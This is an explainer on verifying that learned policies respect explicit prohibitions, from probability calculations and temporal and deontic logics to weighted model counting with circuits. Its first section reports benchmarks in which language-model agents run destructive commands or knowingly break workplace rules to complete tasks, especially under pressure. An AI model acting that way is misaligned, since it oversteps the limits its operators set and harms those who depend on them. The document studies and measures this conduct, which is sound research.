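# Verifying that learned decision policies respect explicit constraints

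## Policies, prohibitions and what counts as a check

A learned decision policy is a rule for choosing actions that comes from training, whereas older systems used rules that programmers wrote by hand. Examples include the neural network that steers a small robot and a language model that does office work by calling software tools. People who deploy such a policy usually prohibit some actions, such as driving into an obstacle or releasing a payment without a second signature. Verification is the attempt to establish, from the policy itself or from controlled trials, whether it can violate a prohibition and how often. The field borrows from formal methods, the branch of computer science that states requirements in logic and proves that programs meet them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) links the field's growth in robotics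 to deep learning, which produced capable controllers that are very hard to interpret.

### Policies and their environments

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in it. A *policy* maps what the agent observes to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. A *deterministic* policy always gives the same action for the same observation. Under a *stochastic* policy, the agent draws its action at random from the distribution. A *prohibition* is an explicit constraint naming states, actions or sequences of them that must not occur. The *violation probability* is the probability that the policy breaks the prohibition, given a stated distribution over situations.

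The following example is small enough to work through with every method. A car's controller receives two *predicates*, which are true/false statements about the situation: "the light is red" and "there is a car ahead". The first is true with probability 0.6 and the second, independently, with probability 0.8. The controller accelerates with probability 0.3 and otherwise brakes, regardless of its input. The prohibition is never to accelerate at a red light or behind a car. This stochastic policy is therefore a bad one, but its violation probability is easy to compute exactly (0.276 per decision) and to estimate from simulated runs.

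The example does not describe how braking now affects what the controller faces a second later. The usual model for this is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) defines an MDP as having a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. It also has rewards, and labels that record which predicates hold in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

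An MDP leaves the choice of action open, so by itself it does not fix the probability of anything. Fix a policy π and the openness disappears. What remains is a purely random process, the *induced Markov chain*, and its probability of moving from state s to state s′ is a weighted sum over the actions:

P(s → s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

In Gross and Spieker's worked example, an agent at position A chooses UP with probability 0.3. UP leads from A to B with probability 0.2, so it contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving from A to B. A *run*, which *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) calls an execution, is a finite or infinite sequence of states and actions in which each step has positive probability.

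A policy that respects a constraint when it acts deterministically may violate it when it acts stochastically, so the check needs to cover the version that will be deployed. Gross and Spieker trained a network to play a simplified Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The probability of ever colliding was 0.0 when the agent always took the network's most probable action, but 1.0 when it sampled actions from the same network's probabilities. With no limit on the number of steps, a small recurring chance of a bad move is enough to make a collision certain.

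### Why a high score does not settle the matter

Most learned policies for control come from reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical *reward*, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. A policy can earn a lot of reward and still sometimes crash, even when crashes reduce its reward.

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained policies for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with seven laser distance sensors, giving +1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. They kept only the 780 policies that had succeeded at least 96% of the time in training. They then used a verification program to search for a sensor reading at which the robot faces an obstacle and could safely turn, but drives forward anyway. The program found such a reading for 752 of the policies. When they added three properties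 that rule out the robot turning on the spot forever, 778 policies failed at least one. They also ran flawed policies on a physical robot and saw the predicted failures.

The success rates suggest that the 752 robots would not crash often. But a rule that a robot must "never" crash applies to every situation, while a success rate is an average over the situations that training happened to produce, so it can stay high despite rare failures. Test accuracy, the share of held-out examples that a network gets right, has the same weakness.

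The reward may also leave the rule out. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained language-model agents on tasks with rules that don't affect whether the task gets solved, such as checking a precondition before acting. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules on nearly every episode. On TerminalBench, where the agent types real commands into a computer, agents committed 3.71 violations per episode after outcome-only training and 0.66 after training with an added penalty for destructive commands. Task success was statistically the same in the two groups (and low in both, as the model was small), so nobody could have detected the difference in violations from the success rate.

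An agent's goal can also conflict with a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios in which the only way to finish the job completely is to break a rule. Across 12 models, agents broke a rule written in an internal document 32.2% of the time, and 43.6% of the time when the surrounding software pressed them to keep going until the task was done. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool, so ignorance of the rule explains almost none of them. A perfect completion score in these scenarios would mean that the agent had broken a rule in every one. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) also examines agents that understand a constraint and break it when doing so improves a performance target.

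Compliance doesn't imply competence either, so the two need separate measurements. A policy can avoid prohibited actions by doing nothing, just as a parked car never runs a red light. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, 91.2% of the trials on tasks with a prohibition passed every prohibition check, but only 66.8% met all the requirements of the task.

### Three questions about one prohibition

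"Does the policy respect the rule?" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from answering it in one sense and reporting the answer in another.

- **Existence.** Does any allowed input produce a violation? No probabilities over inputs enter here, only a description of which inputs count as allowed. For a stochastic policy, a violation exists if some allowed input gives a forbidden action any positive probability. The car controller above fails at once.
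- **Probability in one decision.** How likely is a violation when the input comes from a stated distribution? For the car controller the distribution is the pair of numbers 0.6 and 0.8.
- **Probability over a run.** How likely is at least one violation somewhere in a whole sequence of decisions? This needs a model of how one situation leads to the next, which the car example does not supply.

Suppose a different, deterministic controller reads ten yes/no sensors, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible readings. It obeys the prohibition at all of them except one, where it accelerates at a red light, so it fails a check for whether any violation exists. If all readings are equally likely, the probability of a violation in one decision is 1/1,024, just under 0.1%. Over a run of 1,000 decisions, with an independent reading each time, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or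 about 62%. All three results are correct, but only the two probabilities depend on how often each reading occurs. If low sun on a wet road produces the bad reading, for example, both probabilities change with the weather.

The same gap appears in a real system, ACAS Xu, a family of 45 neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft that researchers use as a standard test case. One of its properties restricts the score a network may give to "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property. It also measures how much of the allowed input space produces violations. For one failing network, the share was between 0.45% and 5.01%, with at least 99% confidence, but a yes/no verifier would give it the same "no" as a network that erred on 90%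 of its inputs.

Marzari and colleagues use "violation rate" for the share of allowed inputs on which a policy violates a constraint. For a finite list of inputs, this is the number of violating inputs divided by the total. For continuous inputs, *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as the portion of the input space that violates the constraint. The rate equals the probability of a violation only if every allowed input is equally likely. Aircraft encounters are not spread evenly over all distances, angles and speeds, so 5% of the input space could correspond to far more or far less than 5% of real encounters.

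Over a whole run, each action affects the next input, so the independence assumed in computing the 62% usually fails. A policy may never reach its one bad reading, or it may drive straight towards it. Some prohibitions also only make sense over several steps, such as the rule against turning on the spot forever. Yet Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, found that most work on verifying networks dealt with single calls, as in image classification. One reason is the computation that longer checks need. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, point out that checking t consecutive decisions of a network with n nodes amounts to checking one network with t × n nodes. For the Turtlebot, one-step queries usually finished in seconds, while queries about a full circle of twelve turns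 usually ran for hours, and many of them hit the twelve-hour limit without an answer.

### What a check can return

A method is *sound* if it never declares a violating policy safe, within its stated assumptions. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "don't know" to every query would be sound. A method is *complete* if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. The verifier that Amir and colleagues used on the Turtlebot is meant to be both, but some of its queries ran out of time, so a complete method may still not reach a verdict in practice. If the assumptions about allowed inputs omit a situation that occurs on the road, a sound method can certify a policy that breaks the rule there, even though the proof contains no error.

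Papers in this area often report verdicts as SAT or UNSAT. The verifier searches for an allowed input that produces a forbidden output. SAT means it found one, and UNSAT means it proved that none exists. The exception is Mazouni and colleagues, who use the two terms the other way round.

Searching for a counterexample, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, is weaker than verification because failing to find one does not prove that none exists. On the Turtlebot policies, complete verification found 2,126 collision violations, counting each policy and each type of collision separately. A fast gradient-based attack found 1,421, missing about a third.

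A question about probability can be answered in several forms. An *exact method* returns the true value for the mathematical model it is given, with no sampling error or slack. A *guaranteed range* consists of a lower and an upper bound between which the model's true value must lie. The range can be correct but too wide to be useful. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, bounding the two terms of x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the value is always 0. The simplest methods for neural networks lose precision in this way because they don't track when two quantities depend on the same input.

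A *statistical estimate* comes from random samples or simulated runs and has a stated chance of being wrong. When written as a range, it can look just like a guaranteed one. For one small network with two inputs, Marzari and colleagues computed the exact violation rate, 20.78%, in 234 minutes. Their randomised method took 42 minutes and returned an interval from 19.7% to 22.6%, correct with probability at least 99%. This interval is an estimate because up to one in a hundred such intervals may miss the true value. With five inputs, the exact method had no answer after 24 hours, while the randomised one took about two hours.

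Two terms from complexity theory describe why exact answers take so much computation. A search problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A counting problem is *#P-hard* if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any of those problems. No known algorithm solves either kind of problem in time polynomial in the size of the input. Finding one violating input of a neural network is NP-hard, and Marzari and colleagues proved that counting all of them is #P-hard.

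Older papers often add that such problems need exponential time, which nobody had proved. Many of these statements relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted this hypothesis with an algorithm that counts the solutions of logical formulas in less than exponential time. This changes nothing for anyone running a verifier, because Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input that fits in the memory of any computer.

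## Which constraints can be written down

A checker can only test a prohibition that someone has written in a formal language. The simplest formal languages can express rules about a single decision, while rules about timing, chance or blame need more expressive ones. Some rules that courts routinely apply have no agreed formal version.

### Rules about a single decision

Propositional logic combines predicates with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). The car's prohibition, never to accelerate at a red light or behind another car, becomes

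(red ∨ car_ahead) → ¬accelerate

An implication counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so a car on an empty road with a green light satisfies the formula whatever it does. This convention matters once people turn formulas into training rewards.

Sensors and controls usually produce numbers. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, use a language called linear real arithmetic, which keeps the same connectives and adds inequalities between weighted sums of variables. "Never speed up with less than a two-second gap to the car in front" becomes

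(gap < 2 · speed) → (acceleration ≤ 0)

with the gap in metres and the speed in metres per second. The "if" part is a *precondition* on the inputs and the "then" part a *postcondition* on the output.

Linear constraints can only approximate some rules. For example, a car's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a rule about braking distance needs an approximation made of straight-line pieces. The restriction to linear constraints is useful because many neural networks also consist of linear pieces. Each unit of a ReLU network outputs max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and Morettin and colleagues write every unit as a formula in the same language as the rule. The network and the rule then form one large formula that a solver can process as a whole.

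### Rules about sequences

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) adds operators for time, so its formulas describe whole runs. G means "at every step from now on", F "at some step" and X "at the next step". The formula p U q means that q eventually holds and that p holds at every step until then. The rule never to collide is written G ¬collision.

"Not until" needs more care. Suppose an agent must not release a payment until a second signature has arrived. The obvious formula, ¬pay U signed, also requires the signature to arrive at some point, so an agent that rightly never pays because nobody signs would break it. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, define an operator that fits better, called "release":

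signed R ¬pay

Here ¬pay must hold up to and including the step at which "signed" first becomes true, or for the whole run if that never happens. A payment in the same step as the signature is therefore a violation.

Whether the agent may pay now depends on an earlier event, which the current state of an MDP may not record. The usual remedy is to translate the formula into a finite automaton, which reads the predicates at each step and stores only the information needed to check the formula (here, whether the signature has arrived). Neufeld and colleagues add the automaton's state to the MDP's state, so that the current state is enough to detect a violation. This makes the model larger, since each additional rule multiplies the number of states.

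### Rules about chances

An LTL formula is true or false of one run. In a windy world even a deterministic policy produces many possible runs, and it may be impossible to keep all of them clean. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) has an operator P that bounds the total probability of the runs satisfying a temporal formula. "The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.01" becomes

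P≤0.01 [ F unsafe ]

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) divides the grammar into state formulas and path formulas. *State formulas* are true or false in a state. They include predicates, combinations of state formulas with "and" and "not", and formulas that begin with P. *Path formulas* are true or false of a run, and apply X, U or a time-limited U≤n to state formulas. F and G are shorthand for combinations of these. A P formula has a definite answer only in an induced Markov chain. In an MDP with the choices left open, the probability depends on the policy, so it has only a maximum and a minimum over all policies. The methods model checkers use to compute these two values belong to the topic of violations over a whole run.

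If the ten-sensor controller described earlier runs with no time limit and its readings are independent, it is certain to err eventually, so it fails any rule that caps the probability of ever erring below 1. For such a controller, only a rule with a time limit can distinguish a tolerable error rate from an intolerable one.

Makarova and Abbas concede that choosing a threshold of 0.01 rather than 0.02 can look arbitrary. They reply that engineers often derive thresholds from component failure rates and from a broader case about what risk is acceptable.

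It is easy to write a PCTL formula that means something other than intended. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, study a simulated drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. They consider letting it cross a children's playground if it visits a checkpoint, where someone inspects the cargo, and write

P≥0.75 [ F playground ] → P≥0.9 [ F checkpoint ]

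A drone that crosses the playground on 70% of its flights and never visits the checkpoint satisfies this formula, because the "if" part is false. Each P describes the set of all possible flights, so the formula doesn't link the inspection to the crossing within a single flight. The formula P≤0.1 [ ¬checkpoint U playground ] does link them, by allowing at most one flight in ten to reach the playground without visiting the checkpoint first.

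### Rules that compare two executions

"Never treat two nearly identical applicants differently" is a rule that no single decision can break. A violation consists of two decisions side by side. With c(x) for the decision on applicant x, and ε for the largest difference that still counts as "nearly identical", *individual fairness* becomes

‖x − x′‖ < ε → (c(x) ↔ c(x′))

*Monotonicity*, another such rule, requires the output to move in only one direction as an input grows. For example, a car must never brake harder for a distant obstacle than for a near one. Program analysts call such constraints hyperproperties.

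A solver for ordinary formulas can still check them, through a trick called *self-composition*. The engineer writes the system down twice, giving every variable in the second copy a fresh name, and then states the rule across the two copies. Take a toy controller that brakes with force b = max(0, 10 − d) at distance d. The composed formula is

b = max(0, 10 − d) ∧ b′ = max(0, 10 − d′) ∧ d < d′ ∧ b < b′

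where the last two parts describe a violation, in which the car brakes harder at the greater distance d′. No numbers satisfy all four parts, so this controller obeys the rule.

Small choices in the formula can determine whether a policy satisfies the constraint. Morettin and colleagues write monotonicity with strict inequalities, so a larger input must produce a strictly larger output. The toy controller fails the corresponding strict constraint because it applies no force at either 12 or 13 metres. ReLU networks often have flat stretches like this.

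Self-composition doubles the number of variables, and Morettin and colleagues identify the number of dimensions as a main reason that calculating probabilities takes so much computation. Their version also draws x and x′ independently from the same population, so the resulting probability is about random pairs of people who happen to be similar. It does not show whether changing one detail about a given applicant would have changed the answer they received.

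### Obligations, permissions and broken rules

Much of law concerns what should happen after someone breaks a rule. *Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, distinguishes what an agent ought to do from what it does. O(p | q) means "when q holds, p is obligatory", and a prohibition of p is an obligation of ¬p. A *weak* permission to do p means there is no obligation not to do p, whereas a *strong* permission overrides an obligation that would otherwise apply, as when a police officer waves a car through a red light.

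*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni) gives a short proof that no LTL formula can express O(p | q), the obligation that p holds when q does. Suppose some LTL formula expressed the obligation and were true of exactly the runs that comply with it. Its negation would express "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. A permission cannot be violated, so every run complies with it, and the negation would be true of every run. A run that complies with the obligation would then make both the formula and its negation true, which is a contradiction.

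LTL can still pick out the compliant runs, here with G(q → p), and for checking a single prohibition that is enough. Exceptions fit too, provided someone folds them into the condition:

G((red ∧ ¬waved_on) → stop)

With many interacting norms this becomes tedious, so Neufeld and colleagues wrote an algorithm that derives the formula by testing every combination of predicates. Twenty predicates give more than a million combinations. The first version also classed every red-light state as a violation, because its predicates described only states, and stopping is an action. The researchers needed a second algorithm to include actions.

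*Contrary-to-duty* rules, which apply once another rule is broken, cause deeper trouble. The driving example in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld, has two rules. A car must keep ten metres from the vehicles in front of it and behind it. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, the car should slow down to open more space in front. As one LTL formula, the pair becomes

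G(front ≥ 10 ∧ rear ≥ 10) ∧ G(rear < 10 → slow_down)

Suppose a van comes within six metres of the car. The first half of the formula is then false for this run, so the whole formula is false whether or not the car slows down. A checker returns the same verdict in both cases, and a policy trained to maximise its probability of satisfying the formula gains nothing by slowing down at that point.

The way out is to give each norm its own formula and to count violations separately. The second rule's violation formula is

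F(rear < 10 ∧ ¬slow_down)

The training method *normative restraining bolts* attaches a separate penalty to each violation formula. Penalties work better than rewards because an implication counts as true whenever its condition is false. If an agent earns a reward whenever "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is true, it also earns that reward on an empty street. Ciabattoni and Neufeld report that such an agent may prolong its journey to keep collecting rewards.

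### A drone's duty

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas keep an explicit operator for obligation and put a PCTL formula inside it. Their language is *Expected Act Utilitarian* deontic logic, and in it the drone's duty to avoid the playground reads

⊗[drone s-stit: P≥0.75 [ G ¬playground ]]

"Stit" abbreviates "sees to it that", and ⊗ marks "ought". The "s" stands for "strategic", because the duty concerns the whole policy and not just the next move. The duty has a threshold because the drone moves in its chosen direction only 70% of the time and otherwise slips in another, so even the most cautious policy avoids the playground with probability 0.998.

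The definition of "ought" is peculiar to this family of logics. An agent ought to see to it that A holds if every policy that maximises its expected reward guarantees A. The model-checking algorithm takes an MDP and an obligation, and works in three steps:

1. It computes a reward-maximising policy by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates the estimated worth of each state.
2. It deletes every action that this policy doesn't choose, which leaves a Markov chain.
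3. It passes the chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which tests the PCTL formula.

On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, the reported checks took 20 to 25 seconds per obligation.

So the algorithm checks whether *reward-maximising* behaviour in the model satisfies the formula. Checking a policy that a network has learned is a different task, because that policy may be far from optimal, although the third step would work for any fixed policy. The definition also derives duties from rewards. The drone gains ten points at the hospital and loses one everywhere else, and its highest-scoring route has almost no chance of avoiding the playground. By the definition, the drone therefore has no duty to avoid the playground, though most people would say that it has this duty and fails to meet it.

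Someone who wants to impose a prohibition from outside needs the PCTL formula but gains little from the ⊗. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas in effect rely on the formula alone, since they use a second algorithm to adjust the policy until it meets the formula. At the 0.75 threshold, this adjustment lowered the drone's expected reward from 142 to just under 120. The checking algorithm also differs slightly from the definition of a duty. The definition refers to all optimal policies, but the algorithm breaks ties and checks only one, so it can report a duty that doesn't hold under the definition.

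The logic is more helpful with contrary-to-duty rules. When the checkpoint carries a high reward, the drone ought to reach it with probability at least 0.7. If it slips north towards the playground, it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6 and try again. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the second duty by forcing the drone north and running the check from there, so the earlier failure no longer determined the result.

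### When norms conflict

Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call a policy *maximally compliant* if it breaks every norm as rarely as any policy could. They prove that such a policy exists if every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once. When norms conflict, there may be no such action, so they use a strict ranking instead. The agent first minimises violations of the top norm, then minimises violations of the second among the policies that remain, and so on, with its task ranked last. An algorithm computes penalties large enough to enforce this order.

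In a grid-world test, the agent had to reach a market by a deadline and, with lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas. It entered a dangerous area once, because it could not otherwise leave its starting corner. It did not cross a second time, though doing so would have brought in more resources.

A year later, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler questioned strict ranking in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. Their example is a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so the car stays there, whatever the passenger or the lower norms require. The earlier algorithm had also needed up to 256 GB of memory to find penalties for two norms. Their replacement scores a policy with a weighted sum, in which each step up the ranking multiplies a norm's weight by a number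 b. With b = 10, a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a slight loss on a higher one. Two norms may also share a rank.

One test used the arcade game Pac-Man. A "hungry" norm required the player to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, and a lower-ranked "vegan" norm forbade eating ghosts at all. Eating one ghost per game satisfies the first norm with the fewest violations of the second. An agent trained with the learning algorithm PPO came close to this, averaging 1.03 vegan violations per game and breaking the hungry norm in just under 4% of games. An agent trained with another algorithm, DQN, under the same penalties mostly avoided eating ghosts. It broke the hungry norm in 41% of games and won only 18% of its games. The penalties alone evidently don't determine which norm an agent will break, so each trained policy needs to be checked separately.

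Strict ranking is still in use. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 grid-world versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert or block a runaway trolley but harms someone by doing so, and scores agents against a strict chain of norms. In one chain, never pushing a person into harm ranks above minimising deaths, with weights of 200 and 1. Cutting the probability of a harmful push by one percentage point therefore counts for more than any possible reduction in deaths. By the same formula, the top norm in a chain of seven has about two trillion times the weight of the bottom one. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can't represent "tragic dilemmas", in which conflicting norms have equal force.

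The garage argument seems right to engineers and ordinary drivers, since no one would sacrifice everything else to eliminate risk. But under the weaker ranking, choosing b is a moral judgement, because it determines how many extra violations of an important norm are worth accepting for the sake of a lesser one. When Neufeld and colleagues varied b in one version of the game, higher values slightly reduced violations of the top norm but led to many more violations of the one below.

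### Cause, intent, harm and the meaning of "red"

Some laws are hard to express in any of these languages. *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2020) sorts laws by what a formal version would have to express. A speed limit needs only simple algebra, but many laws forbid *causing* a state rather than the state itself. A drone above a volcano is in danger whether it flew there or the wind carried it, so a physical safety rule doesn't need to include the cause. But the UK's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly markets, which can also arise without them. Whether an algorithm contributed depends on what would have happened without its trades, which the record of a single run does not contain. The checker therefore needs a causal model of the market as well as a formula.

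Constraints on intent are even harder to write down. US law prohibits spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Two traders can place and cancel identical orders, one to mislead the market and the other because the news changed, and a formula about the orders alone can't distinguish them. Ashton proposes that an agent directly intends a state if its action causes the state and the agent desires it, with desire inferred from the value the agent assigns to states. Checking this would require finding those values inside the policy, and many learned policies don't contain them. In 2020 Ashton knew of no temporal logic that could express intention. Lesser degrees of fault, such as recklessness, depend partly on whether the outcome was foreseeable, which is closer to a PCTL threshold, though someone still has to supply the probabilities.

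Harm seems easier to encode, at least in a simulator. Rosen and colleagues measure it by the number of deaths, and treat "personal harm" as an event in which the agent's push hurts someone. This works because their simulator moves the trolley and logs every collision. On a real road, someone has to decide which injuries count and whose action led to them. Even within the simulator, Rosen and colleagues leave norms about responsibility and counterfactuals to future work.

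The same difficulty affects the first formula in this section. "Red" is only a symbol there, and some procedure must decide from camera pixels whether it is true. The labels in an MDP come from a *labelling function*, which every proof takes as given. In the Pac-Man experiments, the game supplied the labels. Neufeld and colleagues warn that a learned labelling function could be wrong, so that an agent is not penalised for some violations and is penalised when no violation occurred.

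Morettin and colleagues suggest using a certified neural network as the predicate, for instance one that recognises "a stop sign is in proximity", and leave the idea for future work. This would allow the constraint to be written down, since the network becomes part of the formula. But proving that the network's output matches real stop signs would require a formal definition of a stop sign in pixels, and anyone who had that definition could use it directly. A solver can prove narrower facts, such as that small changes to a particular image never change the network's answer. To cover real signs, the certificate has to rely on an error rate estimated from images that people have labelled, for a stated range of roads and weather.

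That error rate also limits the accuracy of the verification result. Suppose an exact method shows that the car fails to stop at a *recognised* sign in 0.1% of decisions, and that in another 2% the network misses a real sign. The true violation probability could then be anything up to 2.1%, even though the 0.1% figure is exact. The car's controller and the predicate network may also miss the same sign, for example in fog, in which case the car drives on and the check records no violation. Certification would therefore need labelled images from the places where this particular policy drives, including the conditions in which its perception fails.

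## Exact violation probabilities from tractable circuits

When a prohibition is a propositional formula and every predicate in it has a stated probability, the violation probability is a finite sum over the forbidden combinations of truth values. The car example has three true/false variables (red, car ahead, accelerate), which give eight combinations, so anyone can add up the forbidden ones by hand. Forty variables give about a trillion combinations. A tractable circuit organises the sum so that a computer handles large groups of combinations at once and still gets the exact answer.

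### Weighted model counting

The car example comes from *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025). An *assignment* ω makes each variable v either true or false, and p(v) is the probability that v is true. The *weighted model count* of a formula φ is the total probability of the assignments that satisfy it:

WMC(φ) = Σ_{ω satisfies φ} [ ∏_{v true in ω} p(v) · ∏_{v false in ω} (1 − p(v)) ]

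Five of the eight assignments satisfy the prohibition (red ∨ car_ahead) → ¬accelerate:

| Red | Car ahead | Accelerate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336 |
| true | false | false | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.084 |
| false | true | false | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224 |
| false | false | false | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.056 |
| false | false | true | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.024 |

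They add up to 0.724, the probability of compliance, which leaves the violation probability of 0.276 given earlier.

If every factor in the formula is 1, the sum counts the satisfying assignments. Weighted model counting is therefore at least as hard as unweighted model counting, which makes it #P-hard. The formula also multiplies the probabilities of the variables, which is correct only if the variables are independent.

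### From a formula to a circuit

*Knowledge compilation* does the hard part of the calculation once, in advance, so that each later query is cheap. It has four steps.

1. Write the prohibition as a formula, here (red ∨ car_ahead) → ¬accelerate.
2. Compile the formula into a *logical circuit*, a graph of AND and OR gates with variables and negated variables at the leaves. *Pseudo-Boolean d-DNNF Compilation for Expressive Feature Modeling Constructs* (2025) describes how modern compilers do this, by exhaustive case-splitting. The compiler picks a variable, simplifies the formula for the case where it is true and the case where it is false, and repeats. Whenever the remaining formula falls apart into pieces with no variables in common, the compiler treats each piece separately. In the car example it might start with "accelerate". If that is false, nothing remains to check. If it is true, what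 remains is ¬red and ¬car_ahead, two separate pieces. The circuit is

   ¬accelerate ∨ (accelerate ∧ ¬red ∧ ¬car_ahead)

3. Turn the logical circuit into an *arithmetic circuit*. Each AND becomes a multiplication, each OR an addition, and each negated variable x becomes 1 − x. With a, r and c for the three probabilities, this gives

   (1 − a) + a · (1 − r) · (1 − c)

4. Put the probabilities in at the leaves and work up to the root in a single pass: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

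If a new traffic survey shows that lights are red only half the time, an engineer repeats only the last step and gets 0.73. Setting r to 1 gives 0.7, the probability of compliance at a red light. The circuit's size determines how long each pass takes, and for large formulas it can be far smaller than the number of assignments.

### Why the arithmetic is correct

Replacing AND with multiplication and OR with addition gives the wrong probability for most circuits. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) sets out the properties that make this substitution valid.

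A circuit is *decomposable* if the inputs of each AND gate share no variables. Without this property, multiplying the inputs' probabilities can give the wrong result. If red has probability 0.6, so does red ∧ red, but multiplication gives 0.36. Inputs that share no variables also cannot conflict, so an AND gate can be true exactly when each of its inputs can be true on its own. Decomposability alone is therefore enough to determine whether a violation is possible in one pass through a circuit for the *violation*.

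A circuit is *deterministic* if no two inputs of an OR gate can be true together. The circuit ¬accelerate ∨ (¬red ∧ ¬car_ahead) is logically equivalent to the prohibition and looks simpler than the compiled one, but it is not deterministic. Both inputs are true when the car brakes on a clear road, so adding their probabilities counts that case twice and gives 0.7 + 0.08 = 0.78.

*Smoothness* requires all inputs of an OR gate to mention the same variables. The compiled circuit above is not smooth, because its left input mentions only "accelerate". This doesn't affect probabilities, since each missing variable would contribute a factor of p + (1 − p) = 1, but it can give wrong results when a variable's two weights don't add up to 1. With every weight set to 1, for example, the circuit should count five assignments but returns 1 + 1 = 2. Conjoining the left input with (red ∨ ¬red) and (car_ahead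 ∨ ¬car_ahead) raises its value to 4, so the circuit correctly returns 4 + 1 = 5. Darwiche and Marquis note that a program can always smooth a circuit in polynomial time, whereas it is hard to ensure decomposability, or to add determinism while keeping decomposability.

An engineer can also use a circuit with all three properties to find the most probable violation, by replacing each addition in the violation circuit with a maximum. In the car example, the most probable violation is accelerating at a red light behind another car. Its probability is 0.144, more than half of the total violation probability, so the engineer would know to fix that case first.

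*Structured decomposability* is a stricter version of decomposability in which any two AND gates over the same variables must divide those variables between their inputs in the same way. A binary tree with one variable at each leaf, called a *vtree*, records the divisions. As *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) recounts, a program can combine two deterministic circuits that have the same vtree with AND, or test whether they are equivalent, in polynomial time. A company could then add a second prohibition to one it has already compiled, or check that its lawyers' and engineers' wordings of a rule forbid exactly the same things.

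Requiring a circuit to be structured can make it much larger. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) proves this with a switch variable that selects one of two functions. Each function has a small circuit, but no single vtree gives small circuits for both. An unstructured circuit stays small because it can divide the variables differently on each side of the switch, but a structured circuit has to use one vtree for both, so its size is no longer polynomial.

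### Sentential decision diagrams

A *sentential decision diagram* (SDD) is a common type of structured, deterministic circuit. *Learning tractable probabilistic models for moral responsibility and blame* (Hammond and Belle, 2021) defines it through decision nodes. Each node is a list of pairs, and each pair has a *prime*, a formula over the variables on the left side of the vtree, and a *sub*, a formula over those on the right. Exactly one of a node's primes is true in any situation.

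For the car, put the two predicates on the left and the action on the right. The root then has two pairs:

- red ∨ car_ahead, with ¬accelerate
- ¬red ∧ ¬car_ahead, with "always true"

Each prime describes a situation, and its sub describes the behaviour permitted in it, so the diagram is easy to compare with the rule. The first prime is a smaller decision node, with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. The root's probability is 0.92 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.724, the same as for the previous circuit.

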